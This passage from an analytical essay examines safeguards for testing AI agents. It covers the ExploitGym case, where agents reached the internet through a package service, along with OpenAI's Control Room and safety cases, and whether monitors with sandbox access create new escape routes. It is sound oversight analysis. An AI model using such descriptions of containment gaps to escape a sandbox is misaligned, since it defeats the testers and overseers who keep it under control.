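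Giving each reviewer a veto adds protection if the reviewers judge separately. If they all rely on the same summary from the training team, they may approve the same mistake. They also all work for the developer, which loses money when a run is delayed.

The September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so they alone would not have applied to ExploitGym. Control Room appears to close part of this gap. OpenAI now requires an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent, and Raj includes evaluations among the jobs that Control Room tracks. However, no safety case has been published, so outsiders cannot tell whether they are carefully argued or only a formality.

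Safety cases have failed in that way before. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Contractors and officials had recently completed a safety case for it. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that they had largely assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and that careful work would have revealed the danger. Leveson similarly warns that people who have to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, so she prefers to have them search for ways it could cause harm.

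STPA could provide that search, and the safety case would then explain how the testers have dealt with each scenario. For ExploitGym, a claim that "agents cannot reach the internet" would have needed evidence about both the package service and the network block. A reviewer who asked for that evidence in June would have learned that agents were already getting out of the test environment.

Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that he did not know whether OpenAI's proposal would be enough, but that fully implementing it would put the company "miles ahead" of current practice. He also reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027. The body could standardize the format of safety cases and perhaps provide outside review, though it would be judging cases from the companies that founded it.

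### Do extra controls add new flaws?

As Perrow argued, every compensating measure is another part that can fail or interact badly with the rest. OpenAI's package service is an example. An attacker who took over Control Room could also stop all the company's research, and researchers who lose a day's work to a Control Room outage may look for a way around it. OpenAI says it constantly checks for models running outside the system, which suggests that it takes the risk of workarounds seriously.

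A protective measure makes a test safer only if it removes more risk than it adds. Suppose containment fails unnoticed in one test in 1,000, and a monitor would catch nine out of ten of these failures. The monitor would lower that risk to one in 10,000, but its access to the sandbox also gives agents a new way out. It makes the test safer only if agents escape unnoticed that way in fewer than nine tests in 10,000. The rate should be far lower than that if the monitor only receives a copy of the traffic and cannot send anything back, but testers should not assume it is that low if the monitor has administrator access to every machine.

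The objection is much weaker against measures that remove parts of the test setup. Disconnecting a test from the internet leaves no gateway to misconfigure, and a shared credential can't be stolen once it has been deleted. OpenAI did some of this when it removed shared services and reduced standing permissions. Testers should look for such measures first and add equipment only for the risks that remain. Any new equipment should fail closed, so that a fault ends the test instead of silently removing a protection.

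### Do strict controls slow needed tests?

These controls noticeably slow research and require more computation. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computation used to run the monitored models. Its new security standards brought "great cost and delays" to frontier research, according to OpenAI, and many jobs involving Astra were still waiting in August to move to the new environments. Such delays do harm if a dangerous model goes on sale while its evaluators wait for a safe place to test it.

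A slow test leaves the public less informed only if the developer releases the model without it. If the release has to wait for the results, the delay just costs the developer money. OpenAI also reduced the problem by giving safety and alignment work priority when it reopened its systems. Weak controls caused long delays too. After the July attack, OpenAI disabled ExploitGym, locked away a whole family of research models and stopped training every model derived from them.

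Controls can also vary with the risk. A multiple-choice test of biology knowledge does not need a building with no outside network connection, and a weak model with no tools does not need live monitoring. The strictest measures should apply to agents that are good at hacking, can work for a long time and run in large numbers.

Small evaluators may not be able to afford an offline copy of the internet or a team on call at night. If only developers can meet the standard, outsiders will do less of the testing, and the public will have to rely more on what companies report about themselves. Several evaluators could split the cost of one well-guarded facility, but a mistake there would expose all of them at once, as Irregular's mistake did to three competing developers.
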